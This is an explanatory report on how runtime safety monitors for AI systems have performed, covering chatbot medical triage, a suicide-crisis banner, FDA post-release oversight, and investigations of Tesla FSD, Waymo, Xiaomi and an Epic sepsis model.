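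Other tests have found lower rates of under-triage. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found it in 23 of 415 responses to psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). But in 97% of all their errors, the chatbots recommended care that was too urgent. This makes the low rate less impressive, since a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never under-triage. The chatbots also rated their own confidence as high in all 23 missed emergencies, so a monitor that relied on those ratings would have caught none of them.

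*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, with 50 cases each. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS's rule-based online checker missed one. Five cases are very weak evidence, because a chatbot that missed 45% of emergencies would still have a 5% chance of getting all five right.

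### Crisis safeguards

ChatGPT Health has a runtime monitor for suicide risk that shows a banner linking to 988, the American crisis line, when it detects a crisis. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the monitor on 14 cases in which people described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in 4 of the cases, and in none of the 160 responses to the other 10.

The banner also appeared more reliably for people who had not thought of a suicide method than for people who had, which is the reverse of what it should do. One case involved a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that described only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 that added normal blood test results, although blood tests have no bearing on whether someone is about to take an overdose. OpenAI could presumably fix this by having the monitor check for statements about suicide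 separately from the rest of the message. That would cause more false alarms, which here means showing a phone number to people who don't need it.

Chatbots' responses do not fully replace the banner. *Large language models for late-life depression* checked whether responses to 30 crisis cases contained everything they should. ChatGPT's responses were complete in 12 cases, Gemini's in 8, and those of Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 4.

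The same failure has occurred outside a test. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* describes a chatbot that a patient foundation runs for people with Parkinson's disease. One user sent an explicitly suicidal message, but the emergency protocol didn't start. Researchers found the message only later, when they reviewed the conversations.

### What the FDA asks for after release

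A company that wants to retrain a medical device after release normally needs the FDA's permission for each significant change. A *predetermined change control plan* lets it get permission in advance. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a bleed detector could get permission to retrain it for a new type of scanner, provided that the retrained detector still finds a stated share of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans.

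These plans are optional, and they control changes to the software. They don't require anyone to notice when the patients change and the software doesn't, as happened in Toronto. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 encourages companies to include a performance monitoring plan when they apply for authorisation. In September 2025 the agency opened a consultation on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures and data sources work, what should trigger a response, and how users' behaviour affects performance. The consultation imposed no duties. Okunola observes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that American and European regulators both stress monitoring without specifying a method for detecting drift.

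In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. This could get useful devices to patients sooner, but it would make safety depend on monitors that may take months to detect a problem, and patients treated in the meantime would bear the risk. Many of these devices are built on another company's general model, and manufacturers may have to monitor that model as well as their own, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

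The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because they say a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. Developers are more concerned about the burden of regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay treatments and discourage investment. It also wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules, which would leave clinicians with part of the responsibility.

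The providers have a strong argument about expertise, since few hospitals could train five networks to check one product. A manufacturer can also compare results from hundreds of hospitals and spot a fault that no single hospital would notice. But the hospital has the patients' later diagnoses and is the first to know when its laboratory switches to a new test kit.

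## How monitors have performed in service

The public usually learns about a monitor on real roads or hospital wards only after something has gone wrong, whereas researchers running a simulation can count every alarm a monitor raises and every violation it misses. The most detailed case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. NHTSA alleges a defect in FSD's monitor rather than in the driving software it watches.

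### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's cars once used both radar and cameras. In mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone, and it turned off the radar in older cars too. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, explained at the time that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio), as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. But cameras can't see through thick fog or dust, and a low sun can dazzle them. Tesla therefore added a *degradation detection system*, a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver, who serves as the fallback.

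On 28 November 2023 a Tesla with FSD switched on was involved in a fatal crash. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the car was a 2021 Model Y and the victim was a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes in poor visibility, one fatal and another with an injury. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million cars.

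NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also led investigators to more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

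If a driver takes five seconds to respond to a warning and then brakes at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 65 mph covers about 205 metres before it stops. In fog that hides everything beyond 100 metres, a monitor has to raise the alarm in response to the fog itself, because an alarm triggered when the cameras lose track of something would come too late.

The monitor also relies on the same cameras as the driving software, and glare can hide a stopped car without leaving anything in the image to show that a car is missing. Radar works in fog, dust and glare, so an object that appeared on radar but not in the camera image would be a sign that the cameras were failing. Tesla gave investigators a document titled "Radar Saves Us". In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA links it to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and asks for the emails, test records and safety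 assessments behind it. The document is not public, and its title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

### Three crashes out of nine

Tesla concluded that its update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Even in those three, an earlier warning might have reduced the speed of the impact without preventing the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the new monitor would apparently have made no difference in the other six.

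With only nine crashes, even if they were a random sample of crashes in poor visibility, the share of such crashes that the update could affect might be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. NHTSA has concerns about both the original monitor and the updated one, and is analysing six more recent incidents. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

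There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes in which FSD was on and visibility was poor. NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. Tesla's published collision rates also depend on knowing whether FSD was on, so the same limitations could make those rates too low. However, NHTSA doesn't say when the limitations applied, and Tesla may have fixed them before the period that its latest figures cover.

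According to NHTSA, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Musk said the method uses the camera sensor's readings directly, without the processing that normally turns them into a picture. This could plausibly help, because raw readings distinguish more levels of brightness than a finished picture, and a car that looks washed out in the picture may still be detectable in the readings. But no software can recover detail from a part of the sensor that the sun has saturated. Fog and dust are a separate problem, because they scatter the light before it reaches the lens.

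The agency has asked for Tesla's tests of the method and a list of the hardware and software versions that use it. It has also asked whether any of the crashed cars had it. Until the results are public, the only support for the claim that Tesla has eliminated glare is the company's own statement.

### A quieter alert

Even a timely alarm works only if the driver notices it. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why, and whether it studied how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to step in. A driver facing a low sun could easily miss a silent yellow message.

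One possible motive is to reduce false alarms, which tend to outnumber real ones when the danger is rare. Drivers would be annoyed by a chime that sounds every few minutes on a bright day and would learn to ignore it. NHTSA has asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking related to poor visibility, and any resulting increase in missed detections.

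Separate complaints show that needless braking was a real problem. The Brake Report (2026) describes a closed investigation into Teslas that slowed suddenly for no apparent reason, typically on sunny roads crossed by shadows. Reported incidents fell from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025. Tesla may have made its software less sensitive or better at recognising shadows, but nobody has shown that either change involved the visibility monitor.

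Drivers also need to know that the system has limits. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may have been unaware that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. It has asked Tesla whether 15 public statements about FSD are accurate. In one, Tesla wrote on X that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight that it "can operate in all conditions". If that were true, a visibility monitor would have no limit to enforce, and a driver who believed it would have little reason to watch for a warning.

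An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026). Tesla's answers to the agency's 24 questions were due on 12 August 2026. A week before then, the company asked for six more weeks to answer eight of them. NHTSA moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The delayed answers include the details of each crash, the tests of photon counting, the material behind "Radar Saves Us" and the changes made to reduce false detections. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

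Much of what Tesla submits may stay secret, because companies can ask NHTSA to treat it as confidential. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same problem with federal crash records. The records now include three more fatal crashes in which FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, was reported as engaged, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. Nothing so far connects these crashes to poor visibility.

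### A question about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. The weather was clear and dry, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus and, according to the NTSB, was the first vehicle to do so.

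Three other vehicles then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, an employee who can advise the car. After another vehicle passed, the assistant, who was more than a thousand miles away in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed it.

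The Waymo car's software had handled the situation well up to that point. It had stopped in the right place, stayed there, and requested help when the evidence conflicted. Everyone must wait for a bus with flashing lights, but other drivers were passing this one. Reuters, in The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question, while the NTSB gives only the order of events. Asking for help was justified in either case, and the correct answer to the car's question was yes.

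The vehicle had stopped correctly, but the human assistant's error led it to commit a violation. The NTSB has not yet explained the error. The video may have been poor, or the vehicles driving past may have influenced the assistant. The NTSB is also investigating a second passing in Austin two days later, which involved a bus on a special-needs route. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

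Waymo had finished installing its school bus recall fix two months earlier, but that fix was for cars that drove on because their software calculated that they were in the way. It could not correct a wrong answer from a human assistant. A stricter rule that let assistants tell a car to stay stopped, but not release it while its cameras still detected a stop arm, might have helped. However, a car that had mistaken a parked lorry for a school bus might then block the road until someone came to move it.

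Waymo could also require a second assistant to confirm any "No", although two people looking at the same blurred video might well make the same mistake.

### Two to four seconds in Anhui

The assistant in Austin could have taken longer to look because the car was stationary, but a driver in eastern China had almost no time. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car was travelling at 116 km/h (72 mph) on an expressway in Anhui province, using a driver assistance feature that steers and controls speed on highways. Roadworks had closed its side of the road and diverted traffic to the other side. The car hit a concrete barrier and caught fire, killing all three people inside.

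Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data three days later. Less than eight minutes before the crash, the car had warned the driver to hold the steering wheel. At 22:44:24 it alerted the driver to an obstacle ahead and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, steering and braking. The impact came between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28, and the last speed Xiaomi could confirm was about 97 km/h.

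At 116 km/h, the car would have covered 64 to 129 metres in the two to four seconds between the alert and the impact, or slightly less because it was slowing. Stopping from that speed takes about 106 metres, assuming a one-second response and hard braking at 7 m/s².

| Time from alert to impact | Distance at 116 km/h | Result of hard braking after one second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 64 m | Hits the barrier at about 87 km/h |
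| 3 seconds | 97 m | Hits the barrier at about 40 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 129 m | Stops before the barrier |

If the true interval was close to two seconds, no driver could have avoided a violent crash by braking. If it was close to four, an immediate emergency stop might have worked, although few people brake that hard within a second of learning that something is wrong. By Xiaomi's timeline, this driver responded about as fast as anyone could expect, but the company had an interest in showing that its car gave a warning and that a human was in control at the end.

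This car's separate emergency braking system might have served as a backup, but Xiaomi said it did not respond to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. In September 2025 the company recalled about 117,000 SU7s for a software update. The Chinese regulator said the highway assistance feature might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations.

### The hospital that turned off its sepsis alerts

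In April 2020 the University of Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI took the hospital's Epic sepsis model out of use because it was raising spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine. COVID-19 had changed who was in the hospital, and fever, once a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, was now often a sign of the new virus.

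In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43% as the first wave of COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

Part of this rise probably occurred because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left a sicker group of patients on the wards. But this can't explain all of it. If a hospital had 1,000 patients, 90 of them with alerts, and 350 of those without alerts went home, the share with alerts would rise only from 9% to 14% (90 out of 650). The rest must have come from patients who were more likely to trigger alerts, many of whom presumably had COVID-19.

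A higher alert rate does not prove that the alerts were wrong, since severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis. The study counted alerts without checking which patients had sepsis. Michigan based its decision on its own staff's judgement that the alerts had become misleading.

The alerts themselves prompted the hospital to act. Every spurious alert interrupts somebody, so a sudden excess is hard to miss on a busy ward. If the pandemic had instead suppressed the model's alerts, the hospital might have taken much longer to notice the problem. A control chart of the daily alert rate could detect a change in either direction. The Toronto monitor flagged the pandemic's first wave, but only when researchers ran it on past records.

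Switching off the alerts probably took little benefit away from patients at Michigan, because the model had performed poorly on the hospital's earlier records. A hospital that relied more heavily on its model would have needed a replacement, such as extra checks by nurses, before turning it off.

### Where each safeguard broke down

To work, a monitor has to detect the problem, leave enough time to act, reach someone who makes the right decision, and lead to a response that removes the danger. In the four cases, this process failed at different steps.

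| Case | Detection | Time left | Person asked | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, nine crashes | Missed or late | Little or none | Driver, possibly unaware of the problem | Too late to prevent a crash |
| Waymo in Austin | Correct | Enough, since the car was stationary | Remote assistant, who gave a wrong answer | Car drove past the bus |
| Xiaomi in Anhui | Late | 2 to 4 seconds | Driver, who took over in about a second | Braking reduced the speed but did not avoid the barrier |
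| Michigan sepsis alerts | Staff recognised spurious alerts | Enough for a committee to decide | Committee on clinical AI | Alerts switched off |

A more sensitive camera monitor would not have changed the assistant's answer in Austin. In the Xiaomi case, the driver might not have been able to save the people in the car even by paying more attention. Preventing crashes like the Tesla ones may require improving both detection and the driver's awareness.

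A car with driver assistance can also gain time by slowing down before the driver responds. If a car in fog slows from 65 to 45 mph as soon as the monitor detects the fog, the distance it needs to stop after a warning falls from about 205 metres to 130. But the car won't slow down if the monitor fails to detect the fog, as in some of the Tesla crashes.

Limiting where a car may drive doesn't remove the need for detection either. After Waymo narrowed the conditions under which its cars could drive on freeways, its cars entered closed lanes.

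### The successes that investigators don't see

These cases can't show how often monitors work. No one sends NHTSA a report if Tesla's monitor detects fog and the driver takes over safely, or if the monitor misses the fog but the road is empty. Investigators mostly see cases in which the monitor failed and there was something for the car to hit.

The nine crash reports don't show how reliable the monitor was, because that also depends on how often the cars met dangerous visibility. If one missed or late warning in 50 leads to a crash, nine crashes imply about 450 failures. The monitor would then have worked 10% of the time if the cars had met dangerous visibility 500 times, but 99.9% of the time if they had met it 500,000 times.

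A monitor's failures alone can justify an investigation, because a monitor that misses common conditions may have a defect that engineers can fix, however often it works. But a regulator that wants to know whether an update has improved the monitor also needs the number of successes. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD on, and for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections for two versions of the monitor's software. The alarm and detection counts would show how the monitor performed on Tesla's own collection of examples. They would measure its performance on the road only if the collection resembled the conditions drivers meet, including glare and fog that nobody had labelled.

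The same gap exists for remote assistance. The NTSB's account of the Austin incident doesn't include how many questions Waymo's assistants answer each day or how many they get right. An error rate of one in a hundred would call for very different remedies than one in a hundred thousand.

Michigan's shutdown is an unusual case of a successful intervention becoming public. It became public because people involved in the decision wrote about it. Other hospitals may have adjusted or switched off their alerts that spring without disclosing it. Hospitals that kept a failing model running had even less reason to publish.
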